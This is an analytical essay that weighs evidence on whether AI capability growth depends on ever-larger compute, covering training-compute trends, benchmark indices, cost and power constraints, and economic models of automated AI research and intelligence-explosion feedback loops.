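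GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its training compute, although the largest training runs of the period were much bigger. The next table compares some of these models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

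| Model | Release | Training compute, GPT-4 = 1 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Under 3 | 141.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About 10 | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Under 3 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | No public estimate | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | No public estimate | 162.5 |

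Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out three days before GPT-4.5 and scored four points higher with less than a third of the training compute. From GPT-4 to o3, the score rose by 21 points while training compute less than tripled. These results show that a better model does not always need a larger training run.

They do not show that larger runs had stopped working. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used Meta's Llama 3 models as a natural experiment. Meta released eight of them, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months, so their methods should have differed little. The post used the trend in their scores as pretraining compute increased to predict how a model with ten times GPT-4's compute would score. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted.

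GPT-4.5's problem was the competition. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that he believed OpenAI saw it as worse at coding than the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. That Claude model scores three points lower than GPT-4.5 on the ECI, an average of many tests, but this lead evidently did little to reassure OpenAI while it was losing customers in a field as valuable as coding.

### Where the compute went instead

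OpenAI had found that it could improve its models with less compute by doing more post-training, the training that follows pretraining and includes reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The new techniques behind reasoning models then made more post-training worthwhile.

In an illustration by Epoch AI, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of better post-training could match a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. The tenfold reduction in pretraining cost is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

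DeepSeek's models show roughly how large the effect was. The company built its reasoning model R1 by applying reinforcement learning to the base version of DeepSeek-V3. V3 came out in December 2024 and scores 133.1 on the ECI. R1 came out less than four weeks later and scores 139.7. That 6.6-point gain is more than non-reasoning models typically made in a year, and it required no new pretraining. But R1 writes much longer answers than V3, so some of the gain came from inference compute.

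OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks the company lacked the time and compute for the necessary experiments. Reinforcement learning takes longer on large models. OpenAI would also have needed more good training problems, and competitors were already ahead in coding.

Savings of this kind are hard to repeat. Post-training could expand quickly because it started at about 1% of total training compute. Epoch cited an estimate that developers were increasing it tenfold every four months. At that rate it would equal pretraining after eight months, and from then on any large increase in post-training would mean a large increase in total training compute. Epoch therefore expected in September 2025 that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

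The final training run also accounts for only part of the compute behind a model. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. It estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, though these figures rely on press reports and projections. Heffernan cites an Epoch estimate that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. If OpenAI's costs followed that average, its research compute grew to about 2.7 times its 2024 level (1.8 × 1.49) in the year when its flagship model used less training compute than the one before.

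GPT-5 therefore counts against the claim that AI progress requires exponentially growing compute, but only if "compute" means the final training run. OpenAI found the training method that needed less compute while it was running far more experiments than before. It is also unclear what a model's total compute should include. Epoch asks, for example, whether a small model's total should include the compute a large model used to write training examples for it.

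### Capability trends beside compute trends

According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Progress became more than twice as fast while the best models' training compute grew more slowly than its long-term trend. A forecaster relying on training compute alone would have expected progress to slow.

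Inference compute explains some of the difference. Several of the record scores come from "Pro" versions, which use more compute for each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 and the standard version scores 158.7. At 14 points a year, that gap equals about two and a half months of progress, although the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* made another measure public, giving the company's own figures for pretraining loss on a fixed dataset. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models. The test applies to models before post-training, so it should separate progress in pretraining from the effects of reinforcement learning and longer answers.

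*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. The earlier rate amounts to a fall of only about 0.08 over three and a half years. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was already that large, so there must have been very little improvement between GPT-4 and the end of 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and sees gains resuming from GPT-5.3.

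The ECI shows no such break. Its highest score rose by 18.4 points in the 15 months from September 2024 to December 2025 and by 7.4 points in the next six months, or about 15 points a year in both periods. Capabilities thus improved at about the same rate while OpenAI's pretraining had almost stalled and after it had sped up. Post-training and inference seem to have produced most of the progress in the first period. In the second, pretraining may have produced a larger share, or the benefits of its speed-up may not yet have reached released models.

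The website Globaia, which uses Epoch's data, gives the current record as 174, which would mean faster growth since June 2026. But it lists GPT-4 at 122 instead of 126, so its scores may not be directly comparable with the ones above.

OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so training on more code could lower it without an equal improvement in other subjects. The figures also don't show how much of the acceleration was due to compute. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation of its research. Testing the share claim requires separating research from compute, but OpenAI's explanation combines them.

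Every comparison between the capability and compute trends is hard to interpret because other things changed at the same time. Reasoning models brought a new method, more reinforcement learning and much longer answers all at once, while companies were also hiring more researchers and improving their data. With chess programs, experimenters could separate the effects of hardware and software by running old software on new hardware, but outsiders can't retrain GPT-5 with GPT-4's methods. Even a perfect match between the two trends wouldn't show that compute caused the progress, because two rising series tend to correlate whether or not one causes the other. The compute series for the leading models also ends just as the capability record becomes most detailed.

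### Cheaper capabilities and a more expensive frontier

The price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Epoch AI looked at the price per token of models that matched earlier milestones on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the milestones, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, though the fastest falls are recent and may not last.

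In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), including Neil Thompson, measured the price of running a whole benchmark. For a fixed level of performance, that price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. This measure suits reasoning models better than price per token, because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive to run if it writes many more tokens. The researchers also warn that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has only been possible with more expensive models.

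These findings are compatible because one concerns a fixed level of performance and the other the best performance available. In the invented example below, the price of any given level falls tenfold each year, while the price of the best level available triples.

| Year | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | Not available | Not available |
| 1 | $10 | $300 | Not available |
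| 2 | $1 | $30 | $900 |

A user satisfied with level A pays 99% less after two years, while one who always wants the best pays nine times as much.

Many businesses seem to be closer to the second case. In *AI Budget Increases, Fable's Potential, AI's Cyber Frontier* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, says its first AI features used 5,000 to 20,000 tokens per task, while its latest agents may use 1 million to 5 million. If the price per token falls 40-fold while a task grows from 10,000 tokens to 1 million, the task still costs 2.5 times as much.

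Toby Ord worried that gains from longer answers are a burden because users pay for them every time, whereas a developer pays for training only once. Epoch AI replied that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching a given capability soon falls. They can both be right, because each new capability is expensive at first, and by the time it is cheap, developers are charging high prices for the next one.

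Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, show how quickly capabilities spread. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 with an ECI score of 157.3, a level that the best closed models passed between February and March. It trailed them by about four or five months, though uncertainty in the scores could easily add or remove two. Smaller models trail by longer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which can run on a personal computer, matched o1-mini 11 months after its release. This agrees with Epoch AI's estimate that such models trail the frontier by a year or less.

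A developer with a fixed budget can therefore keep improving, which is evidence against the strongest version of the necessity claim. But followers can use the leader's published methods and train on its models' outputs, so their progress shows how fast a capability becomes cheaper after someone has reached it. It is weak evidence about whether anyone would have reached the next capability without more compute. Prices also depend on competition and the cost of chips, not only on how much compute is used.

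### What could slow the growth of compute

Heffernan reports Epoch's breakdown of the growth in training compute since 2018. The number of chips in a cluster grew 1.7 times a year, the length of training runs 1.5 times, and the speed of each chip 1.4 times. Together these give growth of about 3.6 times a year, somewhat below the usual estimate. The length of runs is the factor most certain to stop growing. After five years of growth at 1.5 times a year, a three-month run would take almost two years, and the finished model would probably be out of date. Without longer runs, compute growth drops to about 2.4 times a year.

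The world's stock of AI chips is also growing more slowly than the largest training runs have grown. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, gives Epoch's estimate that the combined peak speed of all AI chips in 8-bit arithmetic rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and the stock 2.6-fold, the run's share of the stock nearly doubles each year. At that rate, if the largest run used 1% of the world's AI compute, the largest run about seven years later would need all of it. Lohn and Musser's argument about chip supply still applies, but over a longer period.

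Memory matters as much as speed when models work on long tasks. The same report describes an index Epoch created to compare chips on such work. The test case is a model that already holds 262,000 tokens in memory and processes about 1,000 more for each request, so the result depends heavily on how much memory a chip has and how fast it can read from it. By this measure, total capacity rose 4.6-fold in the year, because Nvidia's new chips are especially good at this kind of work. Epoch expects slower growth from now on, because the move from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300 increased capacity per chip eightfold, while the next step should bring only a factor of 2.2. These figures are theoretical, and when Epoch checked them with Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted output.

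Electricity is another constraint. The 15 million H100 equivalents of January 2026 needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. According to figures in Heffernan, the computing performance of leading AI supercomputers grows 2.5 times each year, while their energy efficiency grows only 1.34 times. Their demand for electricity therefore almost doubles every year, and by 2030 the largest would need several gigawatts each.

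So far, a lack of money has not slowed compute growth. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. Analysts expect them to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027. AI industry revenue reached an annual rate of $345 billion in October, 4.2 times the rate a year earlier.

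There are signs of strain, however. All of these companies except Microsoft now spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in, so they have begun to depend on lenders and investors. OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion in its latest funding round but got $11 billion. Many candidates in the US elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, also campaigned against data centres.

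Lohn and Musser's cost calculation can be repeated with current figures. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's flagship model of 2025, cost around $500 million. If training compute grows fivefold a year and a dollar buys 49% more compute each year, the cost of the largest run rises about 3.4-fold a year, reaching about $19 billion in 2028 and $210 billion in 2030. The companies could probably afford $19 billion, but $210 billion for one model is about a fifth of what all five are expected to invest in 2027. The price of computing has fallen faster than Lohn and Musser assumed. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016. But that delays the date at which the trend becomes unaffordable by only a few years.

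### Forecasts under slower growth

In 2025, Epoch expected training compute to return to its earlier trend, "though perhaps not for long". If compute growth then slows, the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker predicts that the growth rate of METR's time horizon will fall by the same proportion.

Globaia puts the horizon's recent doubling time at four months. Suppose this pace corresponds to fivefold annual growth in compute. In one year, the horizon would then double three times, from an 8-hour working day to 64 hours. If the growth rate of compute were halved on a logarithmic scale, to about 2.2 times a year, the same rise would take two years. At a quarter of the original rate, or 1.5 times a year, it would take four.

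The prediction depends on the assumption that compute and capability have grown together at steady rates. The ECI began growing more than twice as fast in September 2024, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling seven times as fast in February 2026. Neither change followed a known increase of similar size in the growth rate of compute. New methods may have caused both, in which case capability growth can speed up or slow down for reasons the model leaves out.

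The model could still be right over longer periods. Researchers need time to turn larger experimental budgets into better methods, so some of the gains of 2026 may come from compute that companies bought in 2024 and 2025. If so, AI systems might keep improving at the usual rate for a year or two after compute growth slowed, and observers could easily conclude that the extra compute had never been necessary.

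## Economic models: whether research could replace growth in compute

If AI developers stopped getting more compute, they could still do more research by hiring people or having AI systems do the work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large an AI workforce one company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and on one set of AI research tasks models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes AI systems that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's. Current systems do not match experts, but Anthropic reports that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of its research and development work with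 only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

A company like this would need compute to run its AI researchers, run their experiments and train the finished model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only when AI labour can replace human labour, and leaves shortages of compute for experiments and training to later work. Those shortages matter most here, because a company could have millions of AI researchers and still lack the compute to test their ideas.

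### Ten times the researchers, the same compute

Suppose a laboratory with 100 researchers and enough compute for 100 experiments a week hires 900 more researchers but gets no more compute. If every researcher needs one experiment a week to make any progress, the laboratory can't run experiments for the new ones, and output stays the same. If careful thought can fully replace experiments, and the two contributed equally at the start, output rises to (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 times its old level.

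Economists describe the range between these extremes with a production function:

research effort = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ.

K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory that minimises its costs uses about σ% more compute per researcher. In the table, γ is one half and compute stays fixed.

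| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 500 |

If compute is held fixed, adding labour can increase research effort without limit when the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, but only up to a ceiling when it is below 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is twice the original level of research effort, and a thousandfold increase in labour nearly reaches it.

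*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) models the long-run history of AI using the middle case, an elasticity of exactly 1. It sets compute's exponent at 0.20 and labour's at 0.80, because payroll is about 80% of the value added by US research organisations. In this model, doubling computing resources every two years would by itself double output every ten years, which is about how fast AI papers and patents have grown. If compute stopped growing, the number of researchers would have to rise by about an extra 9% a year to compensate.

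That requirement is modest largely because of the assumptions. An elasticity of 1 rules out a ceiling from the start, and an exponent based on the payrolls of ordinary research organisations probably understates the role of compute in AI laboratories, which spend heavily on it. Machine-learning benchmarks and computer chess also improved much faster than papers and patents, with doubling times of around two and a half to three years on the measures Douglas and Verstyuk used.

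### What AI laboratories did as compute got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the choices of four AI laboratories (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). Between 2014 and 2024 the price of compute fell sharply relative to researchers' wages, and the laboratories responded by using much more compute per employee. The size of that response gives an elasticity of 2.58. At that elasticity, a laboratory could produce far more research by adding labour, even if its compute stayed fixed.

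Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. As the largest models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn what works on them. The relevant input is then the number of experiments near the size of the largest model:

number of experiments = x × research compute / training compute.

Here x is the benefit of learning from smaller tests. If researchers can predict the result of a full-sized run from one a thousandth the size, x is 1,000. The price of a full-sized experiment rose faster than wages over the period, although each operation became cheaper. With this measure, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research labor and compute are used in fixed proportions.

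Better algorithms alone do not relax this second constraint, because they make experiments and the final training run more efficient by the same factor. Researchers could escape it by getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, which would raise x.

The available data are not enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no data on each laboratory's research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's research compute that year was nine times its training compute. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the elasticity estimates if the true ratio were constant. If the ratio changed, both estimates would be affected, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their second elasticity estimate could be badly wrong. The second estimate's R² of 0.98 is weak evidence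 that it is accurate, because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

The sample also has only 27 observations. Still, the second version has some support, because adding training compute to the regression lowered the elasticity from 2.58 to about zero. If the first version were correct, the elasticity should not have changed.

### How much compute past discoveries took

Records of past research show more directly how much compute experiments need. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The experiments for the Transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 took almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation,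 although testing some of them required many chips.

About half of the improvements would have been possible under either a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute or a limit of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His totals leave out failed experiments, the earlier research that each paper built on, and most later tests on larger models. They also exclude post-training and the unpublished work of companies such as OpenAI. But people with little compute would probably have used it more carefully than these researchers did.

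The compute needed to develop an improvement is also growing. Among improvements that needed a significant amount, it rose 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, a hundredth to a tenth of the training compute of a leading model in 2025. A company whose compute froze at the 2025 level could still run many such projects in 2028. On the same trend, the median project would reach the compute of a leading 2025 training run between about 2030 and 2033.

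Barnett's count measures the compute needed to find an improvement, which can be much less than the compute needed to benefit from it. Researchers discovered the Transformer on one machine, but its advantage over older networks appears to grow with training compute. A laboratory with fixed compute might keep making such discoveries but get only part of their value.

### Do new ideas get harder to find faster than research grows?

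Even with enough experiments, researchers may use up the easy improvements. A standard model of this, from the economist Charles Jones, is

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ,

where A is the efficiency of the algorithms, I is research input and θ is a constant. A higher λ means that extra research speeds up progress more, and a higher β means that each improvement makes the next one harder. The *returns to research effort* are r = λ / β. When research input and efficiency both grow at steady exponential rates, every doubling of input goes with r doublings of efficiency.

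If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and gradually slows when it is below 1. This is because doubling the efficiency of the algorithms doubles the effective AI workforce on the same chips, so I grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). This result assumes that the extra workers can do useful research without extra compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity of substitution is below 1, a high r is not enough, and acceleration requires a negative β, meaning that each discovery makes the next easier. In that case, human researchers alone could have set off the acceleration. They consider this fairly implausible.

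Chess provides some of the best data for estimating r. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength between 2013 and 2024. They counted a gain of about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the system the project uses to test proposed changes. They found λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, so r is about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

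On these figures, ten times as many tests would make progress about 2.5 times as fast. If the number of tests stayed constant, each doubling of efficiency would take 39% longer than the one before. The model therefore predicts a gradual slowdown, with progress falling to about a fifth of its original pace after five doublings. Because tests use compute, this is the closest that chess comes to a check on the necessity claim.

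The estimate depends heavily on the method. Efficiency grew 55% a year and tests 23%, and dividing one by the other gives r = 2.4, above the threshold of 1. That calculation is valid only if both series had settled into steady growth, which they had not. The more careful estimate is little more than one standard error below 1. People may also contribute more testing when development looks promising, so causation could run in both directions. The fixed conversion from Elo to efficiency is also doubtful, because the Elo gained from doubling compute varied so much in Hippke's experiments.

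We cannot tell from Stockfish whether researchers can replace experiments, because Erdil and colleagues measured the experiments but had no measure of the programmers' work. Chess is probably also an easy case, because a test game can last seconds and improvements found in short games have usually helped in longer ones. Developers of language models can be less sure that a result from a small model will hold for a large one.

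Erdil and colleagues had much less data on other kinds of software: one average rate of progress per field and the number of people publishing papers.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

Only the interval for logical solvers lies entirely above 1. The rate of progress for these solvers came from combining Moore's law (a doubling every two years) with a statement that software had mattered at least as much as hardware.

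Chan and colleagues rely on later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Averaging across the areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the last. If efficiency doubled every 4.5 months at the start, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

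Calculating that timetable requires separate values for λ and β, but historical data often give only their ratio. Whitfill and Wu's model caps λ at 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 1 and the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take almost two years.

More seriously, compute was growing rapidly throughout the period these estimates cover. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the progress credited to research may have come from compute, or from methods that only larger computers made useful, so r could be lower if compute stopped growing. If growing compute were responsible for 28% of the measured λ, r would fall to 1 and the acceleration would disappear. The chess regression had the same difficulty separating the two, and its slope for compute included gains from software. Other omissions would make the estimates of r too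 low. Most leave out progress in post-training, for instance.

### The strength of the current feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues combine these questions in a model of AI that improves AI research. In the model's simplest form, capability (C) is algorithmic efficiency (A) multiplied by training compute (T), or C = A × T. The extreme alternative discussed earlier is C = min(A, T) × T.

If T is fixed at 1,000 and A starts at 10, both versions allow capability to rise 100-fold, from 10,000 to 1,000,000. After that, further research raises capability only in the first version. So even the pessimistic second version allows progress on fixed compute for a while, if researchers have not yet found the best methods for their existing computers. Nobody knows how much progress of this kind is still possible.

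Capability feeds back into research because more capable AI systems make researchers more productive. For progress to accelerate without any growth in human labour or compute, the product of three quantities must exceed 1:

return to research × gain in research effort from capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental compute have all grown roughly threefold a year. They also use the historical relationship between training compute and the ECI, in which a tenfold increase in compute goes with a gain of about 15 points. Under these assumptions, each additional ECI point must raise research productivity by about 15%.

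Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity has actually risen by no more than 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, measured gains from AI in engineering were not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

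They judge that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be getting stronger. For example, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Progress could continue even if it didn't accelerate. At 9% a point, the product of the three quantities is about 0.56. If β is close to 1, as in the estimates that Chan and colleagues use, each doubling of efficiency on fixed inputs would take about 36% longer than the last, compared with 100% longer without any help from AI. These figures are very rough, but they suggest that AI research could already soften a slowdown considerably without preventing it.

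The calculation also assumes that C = A × T. In the other version, the third quantity falls to zero when compute becomes the limit, and no increase in research productivity can compensate. Researchers would then have to look for methods suited to fixed compute.

Early evidence on how far AI agents can get in such a search is discouraging. In an experiment by METR, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers continued to produce improvements.

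### The strongest case on each side

The strongest case that software progress could sustain itself comes from Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They argue that automation could make the research workforce thousands of times larger, that central estimates of r are above 1, and that researchers can already predict the results of some large training runs from very small ones. If AI researchers improve those predictions, they can run more useful experiments on the same hardware. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute "mixed" and accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

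Gundlach, Thompson and their co-authors make the strongest case that limits on compute could slow AI progress. Because the largest gains in their scaling experiments grew with training compute, a long record of successful research does not show that similar research would succeed with fixed compute. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate points to a separate obstacle, since more researchers would achieve little if each needed large experiments. Whitfill and Wu consider the question unresolved.

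The view that AI progress depends on growing compute is better supported by evidence about how past improvements worked. The case that research could replace that growth depends more on what researchers would do in conditions they have never faced, and past data are a poor guide to that. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues points to a slowdown for now, but one of its inputs, the effect of AI on research productivity, is changing quickly.

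Cunningham and colleagues propose that a laboratory test the disagreement by randomly varying how much labour and experimental compute its research teams receive. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

Doubling the researchers may be too small a change to be informative. With equal weights on labour and compute, it raises research effort by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 47% if it is 2.58, a difference that a survey or small trial could easily miss. With ten times the labour, effort rises to 1.8 times its original level at the lower elasticity and 4.6 times at the higher one. AI agents make a trial of that size feasible. The laboratory would have to run it until the easy improvements ran out, then test the resulting methods at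 both the original training compute and a larger scale. Research could replace at least some of the growth in compute if the teams with more labour kept finding gains that worked at the original scale, but not if their gains stopped or appeared only in larger training runs.
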